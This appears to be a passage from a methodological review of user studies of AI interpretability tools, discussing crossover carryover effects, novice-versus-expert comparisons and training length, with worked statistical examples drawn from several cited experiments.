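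Medical trials have a similar problem when treatments change habits. Shi and Ye call this behavioural carryover and examine a trial of two HIV-prevention methods among 247 young women. Participants used a monthly vaginal ring and a daily pill for six months each, in random order. Someone used to the ring might find a daily pill more of a burden than someone who started with the pill. A washout period between the two would not reliably remove that difference, and it would have left participants without protection.

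Participants used the ring consistently more often than the pill, by 7.6 percentage points in the first period and 8.4 in the second. Shi and Ye conclude from the similar figures that carryover probably made little difference. But the standard errors they report imply a standard error of about 10 points for the difference between the two figures, so a large carryover effect could easily have gone undetected. A study of 24 analysts would be much less likely to detect one.

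### Testing for carryover first

In 1965 the statistician James Grizzle proposed a two-stage procedure. Researchers first test for unequal carryover. If they find it, they analyse only the data from the first session, and otherwise they analyse the data from both. Shi and Ye report that Freeman criticised this procedure in 1989 because the carryover test has low power and the procedure can produce too many false positives in the main comparison.

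The test for carryover has low power because analysts differ in ability. Researchers add up each analyst's two scores and compare the totals between groups. Totals in both groups contain A + B + s, so any systematic difference between the groups is c(A) − c(B). But each total also contains the analyst's ability twice, which makes the comparison noisy. In the example with 24 analysts, its standard error is 14 points. The carryover difference of 10 would reach significance only about 11% of the time, even though it halves the estimated advantage of patching.

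False positives increase because both stages use the same data. Suppose the tools are equally good and leave no carryover, but by chance the stronger analysts all start with A. Their totals will be higher, which looks like carryover, so the researchers compare the tools using only the first session. The same imbalance makes A look better in that session. Under the assumptions of the example, when the carryover test is falsely significant, the first-session comparison is also falsely significant more than half the time. This raises the false positive rate of the whole procedure from the intended 5% to about 7%.

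Researchers can measure carryover much more precisely by adding a third session that repeats one of the tools, as *Extension of Grizzle's Classic Crossover Design* suggests, for example with the orders ABB and BAA. Analysts in the first group then use B twice, once directly after A and once directly after B. Comparing those two scores within each person removes the effect of differences in ability. With 24 analysts, the standard error for the difference in carryover falls from 14 points to about 4. This assumes that carryover lasts only one session. If what analysts learn from A stays with them through the third session, the comparison will show only half the difference.

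Researchers can also assign tools at random again before the second session, which Ho and Min call sequential randomization. Some analysts then switch tools and others repeat the one they had. In the patching example, second-session scores with patching would be 78 for people who had used it before and 68 for those who hadn't, an average of 73. Scores with the logit lens would be 68 after patching and 58 after the logit lens, an average of 63. The difference of 10 is correct because both tools now follow the same mixture of earlier experience. However, the estimate is less precise because half the analysts never use both tools.

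### What software engineering researchers do

Software engineers have run many crossover experiments with people, and these also involve methods that participants cannot unlearn. Sira Vegas, Cecilia Apa and Natalia Juristo wrote guidelines for analysing such experiments after a survey in which none of 38 papers dealt with carryover in the analysis. They recommend a mixed-effects regression with terms for person, session, order and treatment.

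Frattini, Fucci and Vegas (2024), in *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments*, checked whether researchers who cited the guidelines followed them. They found 67 suitable experiments in 48 papers, with a median of 21 participants. Two experiments, about 3%, included carryover in the statistical model. Six more tested for it separately, which the guidelines discourage, and 17 only acknowledged the problem. No experiment followed the guidelines in full. Because every paper in the sample cited the guidelines, Frattini and colleagues expect practice elsewhere in the field to be worse.

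Only three of the 67 experiments included a washout period. One lasted 30 minutes, another lasted a day, and the paper describing the third did not give its length. Probably none of these breaks was long enough for participants to forget a programming technique.

The 3% figure partly reflects carelessness, but a two-period crossover also gives researchers little to model carryover with. It produces four average scores, one for each session in each order. A regression with carryover must estimate four unknowns from them: the general level, s, A − B and c(A) − c(B). The only solution estimates A − B from the first session alone, so the second session no longer helps to compare the tools. The guidelines allow researchers to acknowledge carryover without modelling it when they cannot separate it from other effects. Researchers who want to do more than acknowledge it need a third session, repeated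 tools or another design.

Including the session as a factor in the analysis is easier and has no such drawback. If practice adds 6 points, it raises a tool's apparent benefit for the half of the analysts who use it second and lowers it for the other half. The average stays correct in a balanced study, but an analysis that ignores order treats those shifts as noise.

### Recent studies of visualization tools

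Liang, He and colleagues (2026), in *EvoMaestro*, tested an interface for people who supervise program evolution, a process in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to improve their scores. Twelve engineers and graduate students used EvoMaestro and an older interface for 25 minutes each. They worked on a different problem each time, one about a drone's route and one about sending computing jobs to servers. The researchers used a 2×2 Latin square to balance both interfaces and problems:

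| Participants | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Older interface, drone | EvoMaestro, servers |
| 3 | EvoMaestro, drone | Older interface, servers |
| 3 | Older interface, servers | EvoMaestro, drone |
| 3 | EvoMaestro, servers | Older interface, drone |

Neither interface had the advantage of an easier problem or a later session, and participants could not reuse an answer from the first session in the second. They rated EvoMaestro higher on all eight questions that covered both interfaces. On the items about understanding, EvoMaestro averaged 6.20 out of 7 and the other interface averaged 4.65.

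Sensitization is a bigger concern here than practice, since the main results are opinions. EvoMaestro let people intervene in the process, while with the older interface they could only write down what they would have done. Anyone who had just used EvoMaestro would notice what the older interface lacked. Three of the 12 participants had also explored the older interface in an earlier study and commented on ideas for the new one. Liang and colleagues' paired tests combine both orders. Comparing only first-session ratings would be a useful check, though there would be only six people per interface.

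*Set Visualizations for Comparing and Evaluating Machine Learning Models* (Panavas, Crnovrsanin and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of SetMLVis, a tool for comparing object-detection models. Eight computer science students did the same five tasks with SetMLVis and with an established tool called FiftyOne. When asked to find a pattern in a model's errors, all eight succeeded with SetMLVis and four with FiftyOne. When asked to identify the two models with the most detections in common, three succeeded with SetMLVis and none with FiftyOne.

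Participants started with different tasks and then continued in a fixed cycle, and the researchers alternated which tool came first. With eight participants and five tasks, three tasks must have come first twice and the other two only once. In this cycle, participants usually searched for an error pattern straight after a task about finding individual errors, which prepared them well. Panavas and colleagues acknowledge that participants faced a learning curve on their earliest tasks despite the counterbalancing.

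When people repeat a task with a second tool, what they learned with the first can carry over, since they already know what a good answer looks like. If SetMLVis made answers easier to find, using it first probably helped people with FiftyOne more than using FiftyOne first helped them with SetMLVis. By the crossover formula, the measured advantage of SetMLVis would then be too small. Carryover alone therefore can't easily explain the large differences on these two tasks, although eight students are too few to estimate how large the advantage is.

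Sharma and Rawassizadeh (2026) compared seven tools that show how neural networks work, including their own, NeuroViz. In a single session, 31 graduate students explored each tool for about 5 to 7 minutes, in random order. They filled in the questionnaire only after they had seen all seven. NeuroViz received the highest usability score, 81 out of 100, but the difference between it and second-placed TensorFlow Playground, with 78, was not statistically significant. Netron, which displays a network's structure but does not show it learning, received the lowest score, 60.

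The random order prevents any tool from always coming last, but Williams's method would have needed only 14 orders for seven tools, so 28 students could have covered each order twice. The late questionnaire is harder to defend because students had to rate the first tool from memory after using six others, and each rating probably depended on the whole set. Netron might have scored better in a study without the other six tools, which were more interactive.

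Sharma and Rawassizadeh acknowledge that a few minutes per tool may favour tools that are quick to learn. They also say they evaluated two of the tools, LLM Visualization and Transformer Explainer, in a separate phase of data collection, which is hard to reconcile with testing all seven in one session in random order. If they rated those two on a different occasion, randomization could not have balanced practice, fatigue or comparison effects between them and the other five.

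## Experiments that compare novices with experts

Researchers can randomly assign people to use a tool, but not to be experts. They have to recruit people who already differ in background, so the result depends partly on how they classify participants as novices or experts.

### Who counts as an expert

The simplest way to identify experts is by their job. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) recruited doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology for the skin diagnosis study in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*. A job in medicine is a poor guide to what someone knows about computers, and these clinicians' computing experience varied widely. Years of experience are just as easy to record, but ten years of working with one kind of model may not prepare someone well for another.

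Many studies ask people to rate their own expertise, which takes only one question, but the answers depend on whom people compare themselves with and what they think the question means. For *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) recruited 128 people through the survey platform Prolific and excluded anyone with a doctorate, to keep out highly specialised participants. Even so, 59% said they used explainable-AI tools at least weekly, though some of them probably had ordinary chatbots in mind.

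A knowledge test is harder to misunderstand than a self-rating. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) used both to separate 96 students on a university AI course from 83 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The students had to score at least 4 out of 5 on a test of computing and AI and report at least "some knowledge" of AI. The workers had to report that they knew nothing about programming or AI and had never taken an AI class. Excluding everyone in between makes a difference between the groups easier to detect, but leaves open whether the difference grows steadily with knowledge or appears only above a certain level.

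### What else differs between the groups

If researchers assign a tool at random, they can fairly estimate its value for novices and for experts. But even if that value clearly differs between the groups, expertise may not be the reason, because the groups also differ in other ways. The cause may not matter to a manager choosing a tool for an existing team of engineers, but it does matter to one deciding whether a course in machine learning would help staff get more out of the tool.

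Experts and novices may also be paid or instructed differently. Borowski and colleagues paid experts €15 an hour and lay people €10. They also simplified the instructions for lay people, calling the images that most activate a feature map the "favorite images" of a computer program. The higher pay may have made the experts try harder, and the simpler wording may have helped the lay people. *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (2024) cites evidence that gender and education affect which explanations people prefer and how much they trust them. Different kinds of experience also tend to go together. When Furby and colleagues had lay people play blackjack with help from an AI, those who knew the game better also had more computing experience.

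Matching can remove some of these differences. Ehsan and colleagues recruited only adults aged 25 or under, and the two groups had similar levels of education. Everyone received $10, and both groups took about half an hour on average. But students and online workers may still differ in motivation. The students had also already taken exams on reinforcement learning, the method used to train the robots in the study.

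### Matching photographs to a feature map

Borowski and colleagues believed that theirs was the first study to compare how well experts and lay people perform with an explanation method. Their second experiment included 10 experts and 13 lay people. As in the first experiment, participants chose which of two photographs would activate a feature map more strongly.

Each participant worked with both synthetic reference images and photographs, in separate blocks, and the researchers counterbalanced the order of the blocks. They also varied whether people saw one example or nine, and whether people saw only images that strongly activated the feature map or also images that barely activated it. Each person completed 20 trials for each of the eight combinations, or 160 judgements in the main part of the experiment. Experts and lay people saw the same images, and everyone learned the right answer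 after each trial.

The researchers had expected experts to do better, but an analysis of variance found no significant difference:

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Overall accuracy of experts and lay people | F(1,21) = 0.6, p = .44 |
| Advantage of photographs for experts and for lay people (the interaction) | F(1,21) = 0.4, p = .53 |
| Accuracy with photographs and with synthetic images | F(1,21) = 230.2, p < .001 |

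Here F is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, squared. The benefit of photographs over synthetic images was about 15 standard errors from zero, and the interaction was about 0.6.

The F values give a rough idea of how much the photographs' benefit could differ between the two groups, since a p-value of .53 doesn't show that they benefited equally. The interaction's standard error is about twice that of the overall effect, so the photographs' advantage differed between the groups by about 8% of the average advantage, with a 95% margin of error of about 27% of that average. Photographs led by about 9 percentage points when people saw a single reference image and by 19 points with the fullest set. If the average lead was 14 points, the two groups differed by about 1 point, plus or minus 4.

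That result is fairly precise for 23 people because each of them made so many judgements. A large interaction on this task is therefore unlikely, but one group could still have benefited several points more than the other. The result for overall accuracy is also uncertain, since its margin of error is about 2.7 times the observed difference. Researchers therefore cannot conclude from a sample of this size that expertise does not matter.

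Ten experts are also too few to represent the different kinds of expert. Borowski and colleagues divided them into people who knew CNNs but not feature visualization, people who had heard or read about feature visualization, and people who had used it. With synthetic images, accuracy rose with expertise in this experiment but fell with expertise in their first one, which included only experts. With photographs, the middle group did best in both experiments. Some of these subgroups contained a single person, so the mixed pattern may be noise. The researchers also expected computational neuroscientists to do well, since many already work with images that strongly activate cells in animal brains. In the first experiment, the neuroscientists performed about as well as researchers in machine learning and computer vision.

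Poor motivation among the lay people is unlikely to have hidden a large difference. The researchers included trials with an obvious answer to check attention, and the 23 participants missed only 13 of these 736 trials. However, feedback may have narrowed the gap. Lay people in particular said that seeing the right answer after each trial helped them learn new strategies, so the study compared experts with novices who were practising during the experiment.

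### Reading graphs of a model's predictions

*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) compares two types of model that people can inspect through graphs. A GA²M adds up a curve for each input and a heatmap for each important pair of inputs. A CALM, the new type, replaces the heatmaps with extra curves. In a model of bicycle rentals, for example, a CALM shows the effect of the hour as one curve for working days and another for days off.

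The user study had 25 participants, who rated their own expertise on a five-point scale. With each type of graph, they answered two questions about how the predicted number of rentals changes with the hour. Overall, 54% of answers were correct with CALM and 34% with the GA²M. The paper also gives the scores of the 13 participants who called themselves advanced or expert, and subtracting these from the totals gives the scores of the other 12.

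| Self-rated expertise | Correct with CALM | Correct with GA²M | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced or expert (13 people) | 17 of 26 (65%) | 8 of 26 (31%) | 35 points |
| Less than advanced (12 people) | 10 of 24 (42%) | 9 of 24 (38%) | 4 points |

The more expert people gave more correct answers with CALM than with the GA²M, and the difference was statistically significant (p = .031). The other 12 people gave only one more correct answer with CALM. A study that recruited only novices would have found almost no advantage for CALM.

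The interaction is about 30 points, but the paper does not report a test of it. Because each score is based on only two questions, chance alone gives the interaction a standard error of about 19 points, so the data are compatible with anything from no interaction to a very large one.

Task order is another problem, because everyone used CALM first, after instructions on how to read its curves and five warm-up questions about an artificial model. If the more expert participants learned more from this warm-up, that could explain why they did so much better with CALM. This order could also have reduced CALM's lead, since participants had already thought about bicycle rentals by the time they saw the heatmaps.

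Accuracy with the GA²M did not rise with expertise (the correlation was −0.29, p = .14), even though heatmaps are common in data analysis, which might have given experts an advantage. If each question had three or four options, both groups were close to guessing with the heatmaps. The task may have been too hard with that type of graph for expertise to help.

### Comprehension without a comparison group

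Eidt and Feldhus studied ELIA, an application that explains interpretability results in plain language, and found a correlation of 0.30 between students' experience with language models and their comprehension scores (p = .23).

With 18 students, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from about −0.2 to 0.7, so experience may have had a strong effect or none. The ceiling effect in the scores also makes any relationship harder to see. Most of the students had little or moderate experience with language models, but all studied computer science, so even the least experienced had some technical background.

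Even a correlation of exactly zero would not have shown that ELIA lowered barriers for beginners, because everyone used it and beginners might have scored as well as the others without it. Users also said in interviews that they often relied on the person running the session for context, so the scores partly reflect help that ELIA did not provide.

### Clinicians and card players

Furby and colleagues tested concept bottleneck models, which predict features that people have names for and then base their answer on them. For a skin image, the model might detect "plaque" or "scale" before it predicts whether the patient has cancer. Participants could correct or adjust each feature with a slider and watch the prediction change.

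Twelve dermatology clinicians each diagnosed ten skin images, and 104 lay people each played 15 games of blackjack, 14 of them with advice from a model. Using sliders appeared to lower clinicians' agreement with the model and raise lay people's. Clinicians who used the sliders agreed with the model on 78% of images, compared with 82% for clinicians who did not. Lay people agreed with it on 87% of moves where they used the sliders and 77% of other moves.

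The experts and novices did different tasks with models of very different quality, so the results don't establish that sliders make experts more sceptical and novices more trusting. The skin model was right about seven of the ten images, so the clinicians had good reason to disagree with it fairly often. The two blackjack models had test accuracies of 99% and 81%. Participants also chose whether to use the sliders, and those who already doubted the model may have been more likely to use them.

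Every clinician received explanations, so the study cannot show whether explanations helped clinicians more than lay people. The lay participants played blackjack, and some of them saw only the model's suggested move. With the more accurate model, these players made the right move 85% of the time, compared with 91% for players who also saw the concept predictions. With the less accurate model, the figures were 78% and 81%.

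### How background changes the reading of an explanation

Ehsan and colleagues gave both of their groups the same task. Participants imagined that they were stranded on another planet and watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch supplies. The robots performed identical actions, but each came with a different kind of explanation:

- One gave reasons for its actions in ordinary language.
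- One only announced what it was doing, such as "I will move right".
- One displayed the numbers that the algorithm used to choose between actions. Participants did not know what the numbers meant or which action each number belonged to.

Participants ranked the robots on five qualities, including intelligence, understandability and their confidence that the robot could do its job. Both AI students and online workers ranked the robot that gave reasons first overall, but they differed on the other two. The odds of a higher ranking were about twice as great among the students for the robot with numbers, and about twice as great among the workers for the robot that only announced its actions.

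The AI students found the robot with numbers harder to understand than the one that announced its actions, but ranked it as more intelligent. The workers did not clearly rank any of the three robots as more intelligent. Ehsan and colleagues conclude that both groups had unwarranted faith in numbers, for different reasons, and that the students were more inclined to trust them.

Accuracy scores might miss this kind of interaction. Experience with algorithms gave the students a reason to think the numbers were meaningful, but not enough information to interpret them. An interpretability researcher could make a similar mistake with an SAE feature by treating a precise activation value as evidence that the feature's label is correct. The experiment measured only perceptions, so it doesn't show whether the students would have predicted the robots' behaviour better or worse than the workers.

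### Does experience change the benefit of an explanation?

Truss and colleagues tested this interaction. Participants looked at seven charts that explained the predictions of AI models, once with a written explanation from the language model GPT-5.6 Sol and once without. Some people saw all seven charts with the text first, while others started without it. Much of the difficulty of reading the charts comes from their conventions. For example, one chart uses position and colour to show how each input affects hundreds of predictions at once.

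On a five-point scale, the text raised people's average agreement with "I understand how the model works" from 3.61 to 3.96. The gain was about 0.16 points smaller for each step up the scale of how often people used explainable-AI tools. But the text increased trust in the model's predictions more among frequent users of AI in general, by about 0.19 points per step. Whether experienced people appeared to benefit more or less could therefore have depended on which kind of experience a researcher asked about.

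The statistical evidence is stronger for the pattern involving explainable-AI tools than for the one involving general AI use. The regression accounted for differences in how highly people rated everything, but not for differences in how much the text helped them. When the researchers accounted for the latter in their main analysis, the confidence intervals became about 60% wider. If the interaction tests lost as much precision, the result for explainable-AI tools would still be significant, but the result for general AI use would be borderline. A simpler analysis with one gain per person also supports the explainable-AI pattern, with a correlation of −0.23 between use of these tools and gain in understanding (p = .010).

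Factors other than expertise could also explain that correlation. Frequent users of these tools gave higher ratings overall, so they had less room to improve on a five-point scale. Careless answers could also have produced the correlation. Of the 128 participants, 53 failed at least one of three checks on attention and honesty. Someone who ticks high answers throughout a survey will claim to use every tool often, report a good understanding of every chart and show no gain from the text. Truss and colleagues found similar average gains among the 75 people who passed all the checks, but that does not rule out carelessness as a cause of the correlation.

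In *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026), novices rated explanations more positively than experts did, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .082). The novices also tended to trust the system more readily, and the experts were more critical of missing detail.

Higher ratings may reflect false confidence. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026), a paper on AI assistants for cybersecurity analysts, reports that novices trusted plain-language explanations too much, while professionals preferred more structured or editable explanations. If fluent text makes novices think they understand a model when they don't, their false confidence will look like a benefit in the ratings. Truss and colleagues did not test whether people could use the charts correctly, so their results don't show whether participants understood more or only felt that they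 did.

### Lay samples or specialists?

Borowski and colleagues suggest that future studies may be able to use larger groups of lay people instead of selected experts. For tasks like theirs, lay people are cheaper and much easier to find, and a large sample can cover more of the target model. Their first experiment collected only ten answers per feature map for each type of reference image, which they considered too few for reliable conclusions about individual feature maps. An online study could collect hundreds of answers per map.

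They also warn that laboratory results may not carry over to an online platform. The first author explained the task to the lay participants and made sure they understood it before they sat in a darkened room with a chin rest. Online workers don't have that supervision or the chance to ask questions.

The case for recruiting specialists is strongest when participants must decide what to investigate. For example, a study might ask people to find a hidden behaviour in a language model, with and without an SAE browser. A novice who does not know which features to inspect may fail both times, so the tool's measured value would be zero. A specialist might fail without the browser and succeed with it. The novice's result would be accurate for novices, but it would not measure the tool's value to its intended users, auditors.

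Specialists may also use different parts of a tool than novices do. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study in which 36 people examined a system that builds machine-learning models automatically. Machine-learning experts concentrated on the steps the system had assembled and the data each step produced. The other participants relied more on a simplified model that approximated the system's overall behaviour. If the developers had tested only lay people, they might have removed the displays that experts found most useful.

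Furby and colleagues distinguish "human-grounded" studies, in which lay people do a simulated task, from "application-grounded" studies, in which experts do real work. Their blackjack experiment is human-grounded, and their dermatology experiment is application-grounded. The blackjack experiment could include eight groups and test several versions of the explanation, whereas the dermatology experiment had only 12 clinicians, enough for two groups of six. A team could compare many versions of a display with lay people, then test the best one or two with specialists.

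Testing lay people in place of specialists is safe only if a version that is better for lay people is also better for specialists, even if the size of the benefit differs. Photographs beat synthetic images in both of Borowski and colleagues' groups. CALM also did better in both groups in the bicycle-rental study, though by only one answer among the less expert participants. The robot that gave reasons was the overall favourite among both AI students and online workers, but the two groups differed over the other two robots. Testing only lay people could therefore have identified the most popular explanation in that study, but it would not have shown that the students were drawn to meaningless numbers.

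The effect of expertise seems to vary with the task. Expertise made little difference when people matched images, but it may have made a large difference when they had to read graphs. In the studies of ratings, people with less relevant experience tended to be more impressed. But the studies also used different tools, target models and definitions of an expert, so the task may not explain the differences. To find out, researchers would have to give the same novices and experts both a simple prediction task and an open-ended search, each with and without the same tool. None of these experiments did so. Reliably detecting a difference in how much the tool helps each group would also take far more specialists than any of them recruited.

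## Training time and familiarity with the tool

Even experts in machine learning need practice with an unfamiliar tool. People improve much more with practice on some tools than on others, so the length of training can determine which tool does better in a study.

### Learning curves that cross

A learning curve shows how performance changes with practice. One common formula is a power law, in which the time needed for the nth task is

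time = a·n^(−b)

The first task takes a minutes, and a larger b means faster improvement. Suppose a simple tool, such as a grid of words, takes 30n^(−0.1) minutes per task, and a complex one, such as a feature browser with dozens of controls, takes 60n^(−0.4). These invented formulas give the following times:

| Task | Simple tool (minutes) | Complex tool (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 30.0 | 60.0 |
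| 2nd | 28.0 | 45.5 |
| 5th | 25.5 | 31.5 |
| 10th | 23.8 | 23.9 |
| 20th | 22.2 | 18.1 |
| 100th | 18.9 | 9.5 |

Each time the number of tasks completed doubles, the time per task falls by 7% with the simple tool and 24% with the complex one. The nth task takes 30n^(−0.1) with the simple tool and 60n^(−0.4) with the complex one, so the two times are equal at about the tenth task. Researchers would correctly report that the complex tool doubles the time needed if they timed only the first task, and that it halves the time if they timed only the hundredth.

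Analysts need 5.7 hours to complete ten tasks with the complex tool, and a one-hour session would cover only the first task. Many studies allow much less time. Sharma and Rawassizadeh's comparison allowed a few minutes per tool, which covers only the very start of the learning curve.

An organisation choosing a tool also has to count the time spent on slow early tasks. In this example, total time is higher with the complex tool until the 31st task, after about 12 hours of work. A team with 20 models to examine would finish sooner with the simple tool, even though the complex one is faster from the eleventh model onwards.

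Predicting the crossing point from a short study is risky. If the complex tool's exponent were 0.3 instead of 0.4, the curves would cross at the 32nd task, and if it were 0.2, at about the 1,000th. Yet with exponents of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, the second task would take 45, 49 and 52 minutes, differences that noise could easily hide. Real learning may not follow a smooth curve either, since an analyst might discover a useful control on the fifteenth task and suddenly get much faster.

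### How much training to give

With a fixed tutorial, every participant gets the same training before the test. No one is excluded for learning slowly, so the results describe how people like those recruited perform after that amount of training. Participants will still differ in skill, and after 40 minutes one analyst may be fluent with the tool while another is still learning the controls.

Giving participants a few practice trials takes less time than longer training, and the results describe people who are almost new to the tool. This approach suits studies of a display that most users will open only once.

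Researchers can also have people practise until they meet a standard. This guarantees a minimum level of skill, but the results then apply only to people who are able and willing to reach it. Dropping people who fail can also bias a comparison between tools. Suppose researchers randomly assign 100 people to each tool, and 95 reach the standard with the simple tool but only 60 with the complex one. Those 60 are probably the more able members of their group, so the comparison would favour the complex tool. Researchers can avoid this bias by keeping the people who failed in the main analysis.

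The standard should not use the same measure as the test. Suppose researchers train everyone until they can finish a task in 20 minutes. By the formulas above, people need 58 tasks with the simple tool and 16 with the complex one. Both groups then start the test at about 20 minutes per task, so the tools look equally good, even though training took about 21 hours with the simple tool and 8 with the complex one. Researchers who use a standard should therefore report how long people took to reach it.

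### Practice until every answer is right

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, set a standard for online workers. Workers saw two copies of a photograph, each with a square patch hiding a different part, and had to choose the copy that would activate a unit of an image model more strongly. A control group had no reference images. Each of the other workers had one of four kinds: synthetic feature visualizations, ordinary photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred except for the most important patch.

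Workers with reference images practised in blocks of four trials and saw the right answer after each one. They practised until they got a whole block right, and the researchers excluded anyone who had not done so within five blocks.

Workers could have met this standard by guessing. Each trial had two options, so someone guessing at random had a 1 in 16 chance of getting a whole block right and a 28% chance of doing so within five blocks. The practice trials also came from a pool of only ten, so people could see the same trial again after being shown its answer. Four other checks, including three obvious trials hidden in the main test, would have caught some of the guessers. The main analysis used 250 of the 323 workers.

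Participants scored perfectly in practice, but the researchers had chosen easy trials for it. On the real test, they averaged only 66% to 67% with each kind of reference image. The practice scores therefore showed that participants understood the instructions, not that they were good at the task.

The control group did not have to meet the standard in the practice blocks, because without reference images the trials had no obvious right answer. It scored 60%, about 7 points below the group that saw synthetic images. Some of that difference may come from the extra practice or the exclusions in the synthetic-image group. The comparison among the four kinds of reference image is safer because those groups all faced the same standard.

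There is some evidence that longer practice would not have revealed a larger benefit. The two lead researchers, who had designed the task and saw the same images several times, also took the test and beat the workers by only 1 to 6 percentage points. Their scores suggest that practice improves performance only slightly, though two people are too few to establish a learning curve.

Zimmermann and colleagues gave participants little training when they repeated Borowski and colleagues' laboratory experiment online. The 260 workers saw one explained example and did two practice trials, but did not have to meet any standard before continuing. Accuracy was 84% with photographs and 65% with synthetic images, a gap 2.1 times as large as in the laboratory. Lack of practice could explain the larger gap, since everyone is used to photographs but synthetic images look strange at first. However, the laboratory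 participants were also experts working under supervision, and each saw both kinds of image, so these differences could explain it too. Measured in odds, the gap was only 1.35 times as large as in the laboratory, so part of the increase comes from measuring it in percentage points.

### PatchLens

Lincroft and colleagues tested interpretability techniques on beginners in three stages and changed the amount of help each time. Their tool, PatchLens, runs the logit lens and activation patching in a web browser. Users copy an activation from one prompt to another by dragging a cell between two grids of words.

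Before building the tool, the researchers held a workshop for 13 philosophy graduate students with no background in machine-learning research. The students followed a tutorial on the logit lens in a programming notebook and then explored their own questions. Of the ten who completed the work, nine found signs of something interesting. One student gave the model the pairs man–woman, king–queen and actor–actress, followed by "pilot". Several middle layers ranked "steward" highly, but the model's final prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The student could not tell what this implied about the model in general.

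Students had to read and combine Python commands even to answer simple questions, and ten of the 13 had little or no familiarity with heatmaps, the usual format for the results. Much of their difficulty had little to do with the logit lens itself. Some students, those who had been most confident at the start, finished the workshop less confident that they could explain how a language model produces text. Lincroft and colleagues think these students had become more realistic about what they knew. If so, a questionnaire on confidence could make useful training look harmful.

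The second stage piloted the first full version of PatchLens with ten philosophy students from a later year. After a short introduction from an instructor, they had two hours with the tool and a worksheet. Nine then completed the System Usability Scale, a ten-item questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. Their scores ranged from 32.5 to 75 and averaged 51.9, below the usual benchmark of 68 for acceptable usability. The students could not navigate the tool without outside guidance, and several did not remember the difference between the two techniques. In response, the researchers added more instructions to the tool.

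The final sample in the third stage was 61 online participants with no formal background in AI. They were randomly assigned to PatchLens or Transformer Explainer, an established website that shows how the parts of a small language model work. The median session time was 54 minutes, including questionnaires before and after, so participants typically spent much less than an hour with either tool.

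| Measure | PatchLens (32 people) | Transformer Explainer (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average knowledge score, out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Average self-rated understanding, out of 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| Median mental demand, out of 10 | 7 | 8 |
| People who wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 | 1 |

The knowledge test had 13 multiple-choice questions about how language models generate text. PatchLens users scored 1.22 points lower than Transformer Explainer users, with a 95% interval from 2.78 points lower to 0.34 higher. A large advantage for PatchLens is therefore unlikely, but Transformer Explainer might have taught people considerably more than PatchLens or no more at all. The study had 80% power only for differences of at least 2.20 points. Detecting a difference of 1.22 points would take about 200 people.

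One question partly tested vocabulary, because all its answers used the word "weights", which appears in Transformer Explainer but not in the guided lessons for PatchLens. A PatchLens user might have understood the idea but not recognised the word. Without that question, the gap shrinks to 0.91 points out of 12.

Participants took the knowledge test only after using the tool, because the researchers wanted to keep the session short and avoid drawing attention to the material in advance. Randomization still allows a comparison between the groups, but without a pre-test there is no way to tell how much either group learned. A pre-test would also have made the comparison more precise. If scores before and after had a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the first score would have cut the smallest difference the study could detect from 2.20 points to about 1.6. It would also have helped adjust for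 chance differences between the groups, since the Transformer Explainer group started out more interested in learning about AI and the PatchLens group used generative AI more often.

Recruitment caused a further problem, because paying people to take part as novices gives them a reason to hide their experience. Four people had submitted the opening questionnaire repeatedly, changing their answers about their AI background until they qualified. Three of them were in the PatchLens group. The researchers excluded all four, along with one person who had received both assignments and another who had rushed the final survey. When they put these six people back, the gap in knowledge fell from 1.22 points to 0.54. The check caught only people who tried more than once, so anyone who lied on the first attempt is still in the sample.

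The groups differed most clearly in how many prompts they wrote from scratch. PatchLens users wrote 78 different prompts, while Transformer Explainer users wrote one. Many of the 78 followed patterns from the PatchLens lessons. For example, one lesson used a prompt about a favourite colour to show that the model has only the information in the prompt, and a participant rewrote it to ask about a favourite kind of pet. PatchLens also came with 18 example prompts and suggestions for writing more, whereas Transformer Explainer opened with one sentence already loaded. The lessons may therefore explain much of the difference. To separate the effect of the tool from that of its training, researchers would have to give people PatchLens without the lessons, or write equally detailed lessons for Transformer Explainer.

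An hour may also have been too short. About a third of PatchLens users mentioned trouble with the controls, compared with a tenth of the other group, and 19% said they struggled at first but found the tool easier with use, compared with 3%. If PatchLens users were still learning the interface when the session ended, a second session might have favoured PatchLens more. The study did not test whether people could use either tool to investigate a model, so the knowledge scores do not show how useful PatchLens would be to an analyst.

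### Experienced people and unfamiliar concepts

A background in machine learning does not remove the need for training, because a new tool may rely on ideas that its users have rarely needed. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, developed a tool that explains a classifier's prediction through weight of evidence. This is the logarithm of a ratio: how likely the evidence is if a hypothesis is true, divided by how likely it is if the hypothesis is false. It fits into a simple sum:

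final log odds = prior log odds + weight of evidence

If a fever is twice as likely in people with flu as in people without it, the weight of evidence is log 2, and the fever doubles the odds of flu. If 10% of patients have flu, a fever raises the odds from 1:9 to 2:9, which is an 18% chance. Someone who forgot the prior odds might think the chance was two in three.

The ten participants worked in machine learning and had 1 to 20 years of experience. On a scale from 0 to 7, they rated the importance of machine learning in their jobs at 6.7, but their experience with interpretability tools at 3.2 and their familiarity with weight of evidence at 0.9. They worked through a tutorial designed to take about 40 minutes, with questions to check their understanding. Then they used the tool to answer questions about a model that sorted news articles into categories.

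Seven of the ten participants struggled with prior probabilities. On average, participants spent a third of their tutorial time on that topic, and most ended up ignoring the prior or using it wrongly. They could still answer the main questions that depended on it, perhaps because the tool displayed the probabilities. Two participants gave wrong answers because they confused negative weights of evidence with negative input values.

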